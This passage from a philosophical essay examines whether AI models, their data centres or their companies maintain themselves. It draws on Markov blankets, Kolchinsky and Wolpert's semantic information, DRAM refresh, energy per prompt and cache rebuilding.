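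Other commentators are less hopeful. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that Friston blankets cannot serve the purpose the theory's supporters need them for, even if one accepts the concept. According to *There is no "inference within a model"*, neither kind of blanket can be used to settle whether the mind is confined to the organism. That dispute is much like the one about AI, since a notebook can help a person remember as stored notes help an AI agent.

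### Blankets at one moment and over a period

Other critics question whether blankets exist as often as the theory requires. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, show that different papers define the blanket in non-equivalent ways, and give counterexamples to an early version of the theory's central result. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, find that blankets are not typical of the simple, weakly connected systems they examine. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) explains part of the difficulty. The rule about parents and children comes from graphs without loops, but organisms and their surroundings influence each other in both directions.

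Even without loops, a missing connection is not enough to make two things independent given the present state of what lies between them. Imagine a cellar and a lake that exchange heat only with the air. Let b be the air temperature, z the cellar temperature and s the lake temperature, each measured from its average:

db/dt = −b + noise, dz/dt = −z + b + noise, ds/dt = −s + b + noise,

with three independent noises of equal strength. In the long run, the cellar and the lake have a correlation of 1/3. If one holds today's air temperature fixed, the correlation falls only to 1/5. Both are still warm from last week's weather, so the cellar gives information about the lake that today's air does not. If one knows the whole history of the air temperature, the remaining correlation is zero.

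This is why many supporters now define blankets over paths, the histories of the variables over a period, instead of over their states at one moment. Da Costa calls this the proper way to define a boundary, and *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) uses the same definition. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepts that many of the derivations by Aguilera and colleagues are correct, but conjectures that a version based on paths restores the theory's explanatory power. The cellar example suggests that he is right about blankets. But the path-based definition works for any two parts of the world that influence each other only through a third, so it gives more of the AI candidates a blanket and doesn't favour any of them.

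Another reply is that large systems have blankets even if most small ones don't. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) grants that blankets are rare in small systems but claims that they are ubiquitous in large ones. In *One person's modus ponens*, Ramstead (2022) describes an index that is zero for a perfect blanket and tends to zero as systems grow, and he says that mathematicians have proved the underlying conjecture. A year later, Da Costa describes the proofs as partial. Data centres and companies are large systems, so if the conjecture is true, each of them has something close to a blanket, but so do very many other groupings of the same machines and people.

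Raja and colleagues raised both worries in their 2021 paper *The Markov blanket trick*. In Pearson's summary, they argued that someone can impose a blanket on a system afterwards and then redescribe almost any behaviour as inference. According to Ramstead's 2022 reply, they also argued that some interesting systems have no blanket at all. Ramstead's claims about large systems answer the worry about missing blankets but make the worry about imposed blankets more serious.

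Ramstead also suggests reading "internal" and "external" as "tracking" and "tracked". For example, the state of a person's stomach is inside the body but external to the brain that tracks it. Similarly, one can treat the network as internal and the rest of the developer as part of what is external to it. This makes it legitimate to study the network separately, but doesn't show that the network tracks anything or helps maintain the developer.

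### Testing for a blanket

Pearson ran an unusually direct test of the idea on simulated spots of chemical that grow, divide, compete for a substance they need, and die. These spots are good candidates for a simple pattern with a blanket at its edge. Pearson measured the average concentration in the core of each spot, the average in a ring outside it, and the net flow of the two chemicals across its edge. With nothing held fixed, the core and the ring shared 0.075 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Holding a blanket fixed should bring this close to zero. Holding the flow fixed raised it to 0.130 nats, and holding the concentrations at the edge fixed lowered it only to 0.061.

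The rise occurs because the flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. If a person knows that the inside concentration is 3 higher than the outside and then learns that the inside is 10, the outside must be 7. Fixing the flow can therefore make the two concentrations more closely related than they were before.

A band of the surrounding chemicals, about as wide as the spot's radius, did make the core independent of everything measured beyond it. But a thinner band did the same for circles that Pearson placed where there was no spot. The blanket therefore came from the way chemicals spread and could not be used to locate the spots. The study covers one chemical system and uses averages and measurements at single moments, so it does not rule out blankets over paths. It is good evidence that a visible edge and a statistical boundary can be in different places.

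Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, address how to choose between Markov blankets. They say the definition is too broad, because every snapshot of every microscopic element has a blanket. Their algorithm labels each element of a system as object, boundary or environment. The labels can change over time, but no element can pass directly from object to environment. The algorithm searches the many possible labellings for one that gives a simple description of how the whole system behaves. Because the boundary can move, the method can follow a flame along a fuse even though the burning material keeps changing.

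One test used Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls in which a ball that strikes one end sends another flying from the opposite end. In the simulations, the algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. Its next most common solution labelled the still balls as the boundary, the moving ball on one side as the object, and the moving ball on the other side as the environment. Both solutions are sensible. With the burning fuse, some runs labelled the burnt part as the object, although this fitted the data less well than labelling the flame. In a simulation of a cell-like cluster, the algorithm found five objects out of a possible 11, including a simple membrane, a later and more complex membrane, and a tight nucleus.

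This reply is the most useful for choosing a boundary because it provides a criterion and a procedure. Someone could record power, temperature, requests, payments and staffing at an AI company and let the algorithm divide them up. But the answer would depend on what they recorded. Data on chips and cooling might give a boundary around the data centre, and data on spending and hiring one around the company. A system can also have a simple description without maintaining itself, as Newton's cradle does. Beck and Ramstead say that their labels need not have any metaphysical significance, and that choosing the best blanket requires a principle from outside the free energy principle.

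### Choosing by organisation or by continuity

Closure of constraints is closer to premise 1 because it starts from what maintains what. The arrows in the graph do not show this. C→E means that the company affects the power supply, but it does not specify whether the company builds generators or only pays a bill. *A Matter of Time* (2026) gives closure priority over blankets. It treats blankets as redescriptions of structures that closure and other features of a system already establish, and denies that everything with a blanket is alive or an agent.

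David Krakauer and colleagues propose another criterion in *The information theory of individuality* (2020). They define an individual as a collection that carries information from its past into its future, and they allow for individuals without a physical boundary. Let S be the system now, S′ the system at the next step, and E the environment now. Writing I for mutual information, they distinguish three quantities:

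- I(S′; S), what the system's present state tells about its next state. A high value marks an organismal individual.
- I(S′; S | E), what it tells someone who already knows the environment. A high value marks a colonial individual.
- I(S′; E | S), what the environment tells someone who already knows the system. A high value marks an individual driven by its surroundings.

Two unrelated fair coins, S and E, illustrate the difference. If S′ always copies S, the values are 1, 1 and 0 bits. If S′ always copies E, they are 0, 0 and 1. If S′ is heads exactly when S and E differ, they are 0, 1 and 1, because S and E predict S′ only together.

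Individuality on this account comes in degrees, and a cell and the animal it belongs to can both have it. A company might also score high, since this year's staff, records and habits help predict next year's. For a stored model, I(S′; S) is as high as it can be if we treat the file as one of many that might have been on the disk, because its present contents then perfectly predict its future contents. The value is zero if we treat the weights as known and fixed, since no uncertainty is left. Either way, the file does nothing to preserve itself, so carrying information forward is not enough for premise 1.

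### Real, relative or nested

Realists hold that some boundaries exist whether or not anyone draws them. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy writes that an agent disappears if its blanket breaks down, and Micah Allen and Friston write that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary (both quoted by Bruineberg and colleagues). Cells make this view plausible, since a cell with a torn membrane soon dies. If AI systems also have such boundaries, exactly one candidate might be the right S. But realism about boundaries does not follow from the mathematics of blankets, as several of the theory's defenders accept. An AI company also has no boundary as clear as a cell's membrane.

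Others hold that boundaries are relative to an observer. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", because a thinker has to represent its own boundary to work out what its actions cause. Ramstead's instrumentalism is similar, since it treats a boundary as part of a useful scientific model. If boundaries are relative to an observer, an electricity company and an investor can divide the same business differently without either being wrong. This view also weakens a persistence argument that relies only on the boundary, because if an observer may choose S freely, having a blanket doesn't make S special.

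A middle position is that several nested units are all real. The philosopher Andy Clark writes that the boundaries behind Markov blankets are often "malleable" and "multiple". Biology has many examples, such as cells within organs within animals. This position fits AI best because the running process, the data centre and the company each have parts that interact more with one another than with the outside, and no fact about blankets makes one of them the only true system. But some things that are true of a larger unit are not true of the units inside it. An animal finds its own food although its liver does not, and a company could likewise maintain itself even if its data centre does not.

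The persistence argument therefore depends less on which boundary is correct than on what is true of the system once someone has drawn one. Geographers may disagree about where the Alps end, but they agree that Mont Blanc is higher than 4,000 metres. Similarly, drawing the line around an AI model and its data centre doesn't change who replaces the chips when they fail.

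## Measuring whether information helps a system survive

Once someone has drawn a boundary around a system, they can use Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method to measure whether the information inside the system helps it last. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use "syntactic information" for all the correlations between a system and its environment, and "semantic information" for those the system needs to keep existing. With this method, one can check premise 2 of the persistence argument case by case.

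Other definitions of meaningful information depend on a goal or a history. An economist might call information meaningful to a trader if it raises the trader's profits, but the economist has supplied that goal. Many philosophers of biology use evolutionary history instead. A frog snaps at small black spots because such spots were usually flies in its ancestors' surroundings, so on this view a spot carries information about flies. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a definition that also covers things with no evolutionary past, such as synthetic organisms, and that depends only on what the system and its environment do from now on.

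### Scrambling the correlation

The method has five steps.

1. Divide the world into a system X and an environment Y.
2. Choose a timescale τ, and specify how likely each combination of states of X and Y is at the start.
3. Choose a viability function V, which measures how far the system still exists at time τ.
4. Scramble the correlation between X and Y.
5. Let the original and the scrambled version run until τ, and compare their viability.

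Scrambling leaves each system as it was but puts it in an environment picked at random. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give three examples. Rocks swapped between fields are no more likely to crumble within a year. Hurricanes moved to other places with warm water and cool air are about as likely as before to last the next hour. But birds that have hidden food and are then moved to random places in the forest look in the wrong spots, and more of them die within the year. The information therefore does a lot to help the birds survive and almost nothing for the rocks or hurricanes.

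The hurricane is a problem for premise 2. Unlike a rock, it lasts by dissipating energy, yet it needs no information about its particular surroundings. In *The Physics of Life*, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) accept that hurricanes may stay far from equilibrium without semantic information, and regard the active use of such information as a distinctive feature of life. A defender of premise 2 can reply that outside conditions mostly maintain a hurricane. This is fair, but it restricts the premise to systems that do more to maintain themselves.

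### The value and the amount of information

Let p stand for the actual probabilities and p̂ for the probabilities after scrambling. Full scrambling makes the system and the environment independent at the start:

p̂(x, y) = p(x) × p(y).

The value of the information is the viability that this costs the system by time τ:

ΔV = V(p) − V(p̂).

The value can be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better without the information.

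ΔV does not show how much of the information matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that knows which of two places contains food, which is 1 bit, and also holds 1,000 bits that make no difference to its survival. Full scrambling destroys all 1,001 bits. They therefore use partial scrambling as well. A function φ sorts the states of the environment into groups, and the system keeps its information about which group the environment is in but loses any finer detail. Some groupings leave viability unchanged. The amount of stored semantic information is the least mutual information that any of these preserves:

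S<sub>stored</sub> = min<sub>φ</sub> I<sub>φ</sub>(X; Y), provided that V(p̂<sub>φ</sub>) = V(p).

Semantic efficiency is the share of the original information that this represents:

η<sub>stored</sub> = S<sub>stored</sub> / I(X; Y).

It lies between 0 and 1. In the example with the useless bits, it is 1/1,001.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated a simple agent that looks for food. The agent starts in the middle of a row of five places, and the food is equally likely to be in any of them. It starts with exact information about the food's location, which amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. At each step it moves towards the food, and it eats if the food is in the same place or the next one. Without food it dies after five steps.

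Food in places 2, 3 or 4 is within reach from the start, so the agent loses nothing if it cannot tell these three apart. Merging them leaves groups with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which have an entropy of about 1.37 bits. This is the amount of semantic information, and the efficiency is about 0.6. These results depend heavily on the timescale, since over three steps no agent would starve, whatever it knew.

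The simulation measures viability as negative entropy, and the information raises it by about 22.1 bits. That figure is partly due to a setting that gives the dead state an internal entropy of 100 bits, because there are many more ways of being dead than alive. Dividing 22.1 by 2.32 gives about 9.5, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the thermodynamic multiplier. It compares the benefit of the information with the minimum energy needed to acquire it. They illustrate how large this ratio can be with a hamburger that contains a million joules and is in one of two places. At room temperature, acquiring the bit that gives its location takes at least about 3 zeptojoules, and a system without that bit misses half a million joules on average.

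In another version of the simulation, the agent moves away from the food. It still has 2.32 bits of information, of which 1.37 are semantic, but the value of the information, ΔV, is now about −13.7 bits. The amount of semantic information measures how much of the information affects the system's survival, whether it helps or harms. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) reaches a similar result by constructing controllers with identical information profiles but opposite outcomes. Anyone using the method to support premise 2 therefore also has to show that ΔV is positive.

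Even a positive result does not settle whether premises 3 and 4 are true. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say their framework does not address what internal models, if any, the system uses. A bird would get the same score whether it remembered a map of the forest or only a list of turns.

### Information that arrives along the way

Much of the information that organisms use is not there at the start. A swimming bacterium keeps sampling the water. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use transfer entropy, which is what the environment's present state tells about the system's next state, for someone who already knows the system's present state:

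T = I(Y<sub>t</sub>; X<sub>t+1</sub> | X<sub>t</sub>), added up over all the steps from 0 to τ.

Scrambling this information means keeping the starting states and changing how the system responds. After full scrambling, the system behaves as if it faced an environment drawn at random from those its present state allows. For example, an animal that looks for food on the left or the right would see it on a random side. The value, amount and efficiency are calculated as before, with transfer entropy in place of mutual information. The result is called observed semantic information.

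*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to a simulated forager. The forager moves at constant speed across a flat area where units of food appear and decay. It burns fuel as it moves and dies when it runs out. It can sense food within a distance R and collect it within a smaller distance r. When the forager senses food, it turns towards the food and keeps going in that direction until it has collected some.

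The researchers scrambled the information by adding noise to the sensor. At noise level η, the forager's error is equally likely to be any angle up to 180 × η degrees on either side, so η = 0 is perfect aim and η = 1 is a random direction. Each detection provides log₂(1/η) bits. They measured the forager's viability by its expected lifetime, and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

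As the noise increased, the expected lifetime hardly changed until the noise reached a critical level, and then it fell steeply. The critical level is

η<sub>c</sub> = (1/π) × arcsin(r/R).

If the forager can sense food twice as far away as it can collect it, r/R is 1/2, the arcsine is 30 degrees and η<sub>c</sub> is 1/6. The forager therefore needs log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, per detection. This is because a forager that first senses food at the edge of its range gets close enough to collect it only if its heading is off by 30 degrees or less. The forager's speed and fuel consumption do not affect the threshold, and Sowinski and colleagues found the same threshold for several other search patterns. According to Bartlett and colleagues, other researchers have since found similar thresholds in models of a planet's biosphere and of networks of oscillators.

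A forager with a useless sensor still runs into food by chance. Sowinski and colleagues calculate its expected lifetime as

V(0) = (s₀/μ) / (1 − v/v*),

where s₀ is its starting fuel, μ the rate at which it burns fuel, v its speed, and v* the speed at which chance encounters supply as much fuel as it burns. At half that speed, it lives twice as long as its starting fuel alone would allow. As v approaches v*, its expected lifetime grows without limit.

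This is a better counterexample to premise 2 than the hurricane, because the forager collects its own fuel. In rich enough surroundings, it can keep going without information about where anything is. According to LuValle and colleagues, a system needs information to regulate itself successfully when the challenges it faces are unpredictable, they require different responses, and the information has no other route to the system's output. Premise 2 is much more plausible with these conditions added, but then one has to check that a given system meets them.

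### What counts as going on existing

Negative entropy is useful as a viability function because it connects viability to heat and work, and because a system with high entropy can rarely be in the small set of states in which it functions. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert also note that a system can have low entropy and still be in the wrong states, and that the measure may not distinguish a system from one it has turned into, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy. As an alternative, they suggest the probability that the system is in a specified set of viable states.

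The probability that a system is in a viable state suits AI better than entropy does, because an erased disk also has low entropy. If every copy of a file ended up as a row of zeros, the entropy would be zero, the best possible score. But using the probability requires someone to specify which states are viable. If a company goes bankrupt and a competitor takes over its products, it is not obvious whether the company still exists. The same is true of a deleted file that could be restored from a backup.

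Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist determines the viability function from outside. In 2025, Bartlett and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, wrote that viability emerges from the dynamics of a system and its environment rather than being imposed from outside. Both statements are partly right, because the dynamics determine how likely survival is once someone has defined it. Biologists have little freedom in defining a cell's survival, since a dead cell does not recover, but there is more freedom in defining survival for a company or a file.

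*On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) widens the definition to cover information that a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence". This is reasonable in engineering, but a device can achieve a doctor's goal without doing anything to maintain itself. In *Causal Leverage Density*, Bartlett (2024) drops viability, partly because a neural network may not have an organism's link to its own survival. He scrambles some information, measures how much the probabilities of the wider system's future states change, and divides by the number of bits scrambled. One of his examples is the Buddha's teaching, which has influenced the world for 2,500 years but had little to do with the Buddha's own survival. He suggests that AI researchers could apply the measure to their networks' weights. It might show that the weights have large effects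 on the world, but the persistence argument is about effects on the system's own existence.

### A company and its stored file

This example and its numbers are invented. A company's customers mainly want help with either programming or writing, with equal probability, and their needs stay the same for three years. The company has a model whose weights suit one kind of customer. At the start, the weights always match the customers' needs, so they hold 1 bit of information about those needs, which is available nowhere else in the company. Viability is the probability that the system still exists after three years. Scrambling the weights across many such companies gives half of them the wrong weights.

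| System | Timescale | Survival if the bit is right | Survival if it is wrong | Survival after scrambling | Value of the bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Three years | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.175 |
| The stored file of weights | One month | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| The stored file of weights | Three years | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The company does better with the right weights because it sells more. There are only two kinds of customer, so any scrambling destroys the whole bit, which means that all of the information is semantic and the efficiency is 1. Over a month, the file is equally likely to survive whatever it contains, so it has no semantic information. Over three years, the company deletes files that turn out to be useless. The file then has 1 bit of semantic information and an efficiency of 1, and the bit is worth more to the file than to the company.

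But the file does nothing to maintain itself. It lasts because people find it useful, much as a library might keep the more accurate of two old maps. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's verbal definition of semantic information, as what a system needs "to maintain its own existence", would exclude the file. Their formulas, however, use only the probability that the system exists at time τ, regardless of who maintains it. A system can therefore pass the test even when premise 1 is false.

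Nothing about the file makes a month the right timescale, although choosing it would avoid the problem. Kolchinsky and Wolpert recommend a timescale over which the information has some effect on survival. For human beings, they suggest anything from about a tenth of a second to about a hundred years. For the file, three years fits their recommendation better than a month.

A more promising remedy is to check who maintains the parts that use the information. *A Matter of Time* proposes a "semantic closure index", which covers a system's interpreters, the parts that connect what the system measures to what it does. The index weights each interpreter by how much it matters to the system's viability, and a further factor records whether the processes that maintain it are inside the system. The file's interpreters are the chips and software that run the model, and other people maintain all of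 them, so the file would score zero. The company would get credit for whatever its own staff maintain. The index is right about the file, but only because it adds the kind of facts about upkeep that premise 1 requires.

### Choosing the system by its score

Kolchinsky and Wolpert state that their results depend on the chosen division of the world, the timescale and the starting probabilities. They say these choices are generally subjective, but suggest a more objective approach, which is to pick the ones that maximise semantic information. For example, one can keep the system and timescale fixed and search for the starting probabilities that give the highest ΔV. This identifies the circumstances in which the system benefits most from the information it has.

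They propose extending the search to timescales and divisions of the world. They suggest treating autonomous agency as a matter of degree, so that a system that scores higher for semantic information counts as more of an agent. The search could then find agents automatically. *Hybrid Life* (2022) describes their related conjecture that autonomous agents will generally have high levels of both stored and observed semantic information. If the search worked, it would also solve the problem of choosing S. But they leave open which measure to maximise, and Bartlett also leaves the search for subsystems that contain semantic information to future work.

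The search does not pick out the company in the example above. The bit is worth most to the file over three years, at 0.30 against 0.175. Value per bit gives the same ranking, since both hold 1 bit, and the amount of semantic information gives a tie. The numbers are invented, so they show only that the proposal can fail, but the reason for the failure is general. A high ΔV means that a system does badly when it is wrong. If the company had savings and other products, and had a 0.94 probability of surviving a wrong guess, the bit would be worth only 0.005 to it. A search for the highest ΔV can therefore pass over a robust system that maintains itself and select a fragile object that depends on its owner.

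Viability is also hard to compare between systems. The 0.175 refers to the survival of a company and the 0.30 to the survival of a file, and survival is defined differently for each. Negative entropy provides a common scale, but it may favour a system simply for having more parts that could fall into disorder.

Researchers have had mixed results with other measures of this kind. *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) looks for an agent's boundary by measuring how far the parts of a system work as a unit. When the agent and its environment influence each other equally, either the agent alone or the two together can score highest, depending on the strength of the connections. LuValle and colleagues let the observer choose the boundary at first. They suggest a criterion for future work, that a real individual should show up under many plausible boundaries. In the toy example,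 the bit matters over three years whether one draws the boundary around the file or the company. That makes it more credible that the bit matters, but it doesn't favour either boundary.

Limiting the search to systems that have closure of constraints would exclude the file, but closure would then mostly determine which system is chosen.

### Deletion as an influence from outside

Observed semantic information might seem to avoid the problem with the file, because Kolchinsky and Wolpert present it as a definition of observation and a file does not observe anything.

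With the numbers above, the file does score zero on this measure, but the company does too, so the measure fails to distinguish them. The weights are always right and the customers' needs never change, so anyone who knows what is in the file already knows the needs. The environment's state therefore adds nothing to a prediction of what will happen to the file, and the transfer entropy is zero. The same is true of the company, because its weights already contain the only bit that matters.

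The result is different if the weights are right only half the time, at random, so that the file holds no information at the start. Suppose the company reviews its files twice in three years, and the right file has a 0.95 chance of surviving each review and the wrong one a 0.55 chance. Their chances of surviving both reviews are about 0.90 and 0.30, as before, and the average is about 0.60. After full scrambling, a file has a 0.75 chance of surviving each review, whatever the customers need, so its chance of surviving both is 0.75², or about 0.56. The value of the transfer entropy is the difference, 0.04.

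The difference arises because, without scrambling, the first review removes mostly wrong files, so the remaining files do better in the second. After scrambling, the first review removes right and wrong files equally often. The transfer entropy is about 0.17 bits in the first review and 0.13 in the second, and all 0.30 bits count as observed semantic information. The file therefore counts as observing its surroundings, even though someone only inspects it and sometimes deletes it.

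Transfer entropy has this result because it counts any dependence of a system's next state on its environment, and deletion is a change of state. On this measure, a letter receives information when somebody burns it, just as a man does when he reads a warning. LuValle and colleagues point out that transfer entropy measures prediction, which can differ from causal influence, and prefer to measure the effects of deliberate changes. That would not help here because the influence is causal. If someone changed the customers' needs, the company would delete different files.

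Kolchinsky and Wolpert briefly mention a measure in the opposite direction, from the system to the environment. Their example is a person with an artificial pancreas, which reads blood sugar and delivers insulin. This measure describes the file better because the company inspects the file and acts on what it finds. But it also puts the file in the same class as the person, whose body does most of its own upkeep.

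### The energy cost of useless memory

The result by Still and colleagues that links wasted energy to nostalgia, the part of a memory that does not help with prediction, does not require anyone to define survival. It might therefore provide a route from energy to modelling that avoids the problem with the file. In their setting, time passes in alternating steps. In a work step, the outside signal changes while the system stays as it is, and this changes the system's energy. In a relaxation step, the signal stays the same and the system responds, exchanging heat with its surroundings. Over the whole process,

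k<sub>B</sub>T ln 2 × Σ (I<sub>mem</sub> − I<sub>pred</sub>) ≤ W<sub>diss</sub>.

This is an inequality because the system also wastes energy as it relaxes. *Energy dissipation and information flow in coupled Markovian systems* (2018) studies how close the two sides are in simple systems. Nostalgia accounts for most of the waste when the system relaxes quickly and the environment drives it strongly, and for a smaller share when the driving is weak.

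*On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* concludes from this result that any system that operates efficiently enough must encode a compressed, predictive representation of its environment. If this were right, any efficient system with a memory would satisfy premise 3. For an AI model, we would still have to ask which part contained the representation.

The theorem separates the system's state, which changes with the signal, from the rule for those changes, which Still and colleagues assume is fixed. In a running language model, the signal is the incoming text, and the state consists of the activations and the cached states, which are results the process keeps from earlier text to avoid recalculating them. The weights do not change during use, so they belong to the rule. I<sub>mem</sub> and I<sub>pred</sub> therefore measure information in the activations and cached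 states but not in the weights. The assumption that the system does not affect the signal also fails when the model writes an answer, because each piece of text it produces becomes part of its next input.

The weights could still matter indirectly. The activations can predict the next piece of text only if the rule makes them predictive, and the rule does this because of what the weights acquired in training. Still and colleagues suggest that natural selection may favour energy-efficient rules in organisms. One might similarly argue that an efficient AI system must have weights that encode regularities in language.

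This argument is very weak for present machines because the energy involved is so small. Suppose the signal is one piece of text at a time, from a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces. The state can then carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6, bits of information about the present piece. If all of that information were useless for predicting the next piece, the minimum waste would be about 5 × 10<sup>-20</sup> joules. A machine that spent 1 joule on each piece would use about 20 billion billion times as much, so making its activations perfectly predictive would not noticeably change the operator's electricity bill.

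## The model by itself and the model with its data centre

The narrowest candidate for S is the stored model. Whether preserving its weights takes energy depends on the kind of memory they are stored in.

### How memory holds the weights

On a hard disk, each bit is a patch of magnetic grains that point in one of two directions. At room temperature, reversing a grain takes dozens of times the energy of thermal motion, so the pattern lasts for years without power. Flash memory stores bits as electrons trapped behind a thin layer of insulation, but the electrons slowly leak out. A new flash drive can usually keep its data for years without power, but a heavily used one in a warm room may start to lose data within months. When the drive has power, a processor inside it can move data out of cells that have become hard to read.

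To run a model, the operator copies the weights into the working memory of the chips, most of which is dynamic memory (DRAM). Each DRAM cell holds one bit as charge on a capacitor, and the charge soon leaks away. Refresh circuits therefore read every row of cells and write it back, typically at least once every 64 milliseconds. GPT-3's 175 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 2.8 trillion cells, and the circuits recharge each about fifteen times a second. The processors also contain a much smaller amount of static memory, which needs no refreshing but loses its contents when the power fails.

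A file on a disk therefore lasts passively, but weights in DRAM need constant repair and disappear soon after a power cut. A model in DRAM is thus the best candidate for a stored model that satisfies premise 1, but the refresh circuits do the repair, and they would preserve a spreadsheet or a string of random digits in the same way.

The running model's one contribution is to recharge the memory cells that hold its weights, but this is not what maintains them. Reading a row of DRAM drains its capacitors, so the chip writes the row back after every read, and a model producing text reads its weights many times a second. However, refresh circuits also recharge the cells on a schedule, whether or not the model is running, so the weights would last just as long if the model stopped while the power stayed on.

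Refreshing also does not correct errors. If a stray particle flips a bit, the circuits keep rewriting the wrong value until something corrects it. Most server memory therefore has error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware correct a single wrong bit. After a larger failure, the operator's software reloads the weights from storage. *LUMEN* (2026), a study of recovery from server failures, assumes that every failure requires a complete reload. The weights then survive because of the copy on a disk or flash drive, the copy that needs the least upkeep.

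### What a running process does with its energy

The running model dissipates energy. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses power readings from Google's servers to calculate how much energy the company's Gemini assistant consumes. In May 2025 the median text prompt took 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, slightly less than the energy used by nine seconds of television. The figure includes the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, cooling, power conversion, and machines kept idle in case demand rises, which account for about a tenth of the total. Most earlier studies mainly count the active AI chips, and by that narrower measure the same prompt takes 0.10 watt-hours.

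Other published figures cover different things. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT prompt in June 2025 but did not explain what this included. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. According to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), public figures differ by more than a factor of ten, and readers can't tell from a single average how much more energy a long answer takes. Google's figure is the best documented of these because it comes from measurements on working servers, although Google took the measurements itself, and a median gives little information about the longest tasks.

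Google's two figures differ by a factor of 2.4 because they use different boundaries, but the process does not obtain its own energy under either one. The operator connects the servers to a power supply. A process that writes a longer answer makes the chips draw more current, but this does nothing to secure the supply. Elsworth and colleagues also report that Google cut the energy for the median prompt by a factor of 33 in a year. An animal that needed 33 times less food would be much safer from starvation, but the processes that answer prompts became no safer from losing power, because their activity had never kept the power on.

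A running process supplies one thing it needs, because the text it produces becomes part of its next input, much as a candle flame melts the wax it burns. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that this recursion allows a language model to do somewhat more than react to a prompt. But the text does not wear out, so producing more of it is not repair. Most answers also end because the model produces an end-of-text marker, which means the process's own output stops it.

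A process also does not decay while it is inactive. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that an operator can suspend the computation indefinitely after any word and use the hardware for something else. When the computation resumes, the answer is the same as it would have been without the pause. Nobody can pause a cook's brain while a pan is boiling, and the pan would boil over if they did. A frozen embryo can also be paused, but it rebuilds itself after thawing, while the process goes back to using chips, power and weights that others maintain.

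### What lasts when a conversation changes machines

Philosophers have recently discussed what would have the mind if a language model had anything like one. Each of their answers implies something about which physical thing lasts through a conversation, although they are not asking about upkeep. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) takes four candidates from a 2025 paper by David Chalmers.

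| Candidate | What it is | What lasts through a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The mathematical function that the architecture and weights define | Some copy of the weights, anywhere |
| The physical instance | The hardware that runs the model for a period | One server, which may handle only part of the conversation |
| The virtual instance | The model as it runs on one conversation, on any hardware | The text, and copies of the same weights |
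| The thread | A series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the last | The text |

The physical instance would be the easiest candidate for a persistence argument, because it is an object in one place that uses electricity, but services often spread a conversation over several machines. In Chalmers's example, a server in New York processes one message, a server in Texas the next and a server in California the third. Each server also handles other people's conversations at the same time. The philosopher Derek Shiller concludes that starting from a physical system yields no natural candidate. He prefers to start from the pattern of activity and then find the hardware that carries it out. That method may be right for minds, but it works in the opposite direction from premise 1, which starts from an identifiable system and concerns what that system does to keep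 itself going.

Chalmers favours the thread, which continues even if the service switches to a different model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin argue for the virtual instance, because the results that a model caches from earlier text can include something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the model had started the line. If a different model takes over halfway through the line, it has the words so far but not this cache, and it may end on "habit" instead.

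When the same model moves to another server, the usual practice is to discard the cache and rebuild it from the text, because the text is much smaller. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, each piece of text adds two vectors of 128 numbers for each of 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers. That makes 163,840 numbers, or about 330 kilobytes at two bytes each. After 10,000 pieces, the cache takes up about 3.3 gigabytes and the text perhaps 40 kilobytes. The new server runs the same weights over the text and produces almost exactly the same cache, including the plan to write "rabbit".

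Among the narrow candidates, this is the closest to self-repair. The model's own computation recreates lost working state, and without it the conversation could not continue in the same way. But the computation does not recreate the weights, the text or the chip, all of which it needs to rebuild anything. The service's software also controls when the recomputation starts. Engineers can even do without the recomputation by protecting the cache directly, as *GhostServe* (2026) proposes for long conversations.

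Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, tested copying and rebuilding on several openly available models. Copied states behaved identically to the originals when the random choices were the same, and rebuilding preserved a model's computational state when a new process replaced the old one. Khadangi still counts the replacement as a break in physical continuity, and asks which process "the AI" refers to across copies, restored backups and changing hardware. The physical link between one machine's part of a conversation and the next is usually a small text file, which lasts because the operator stores it.

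### Dependence on others and definitions of life

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the individuality condition for agency, which requires a system to distinguish itself from its environment through its own activity. They argue that people and tools outside the model create and maintain it, that others fix its environment in advance, and that its own activity does not even directly affect the model itself.

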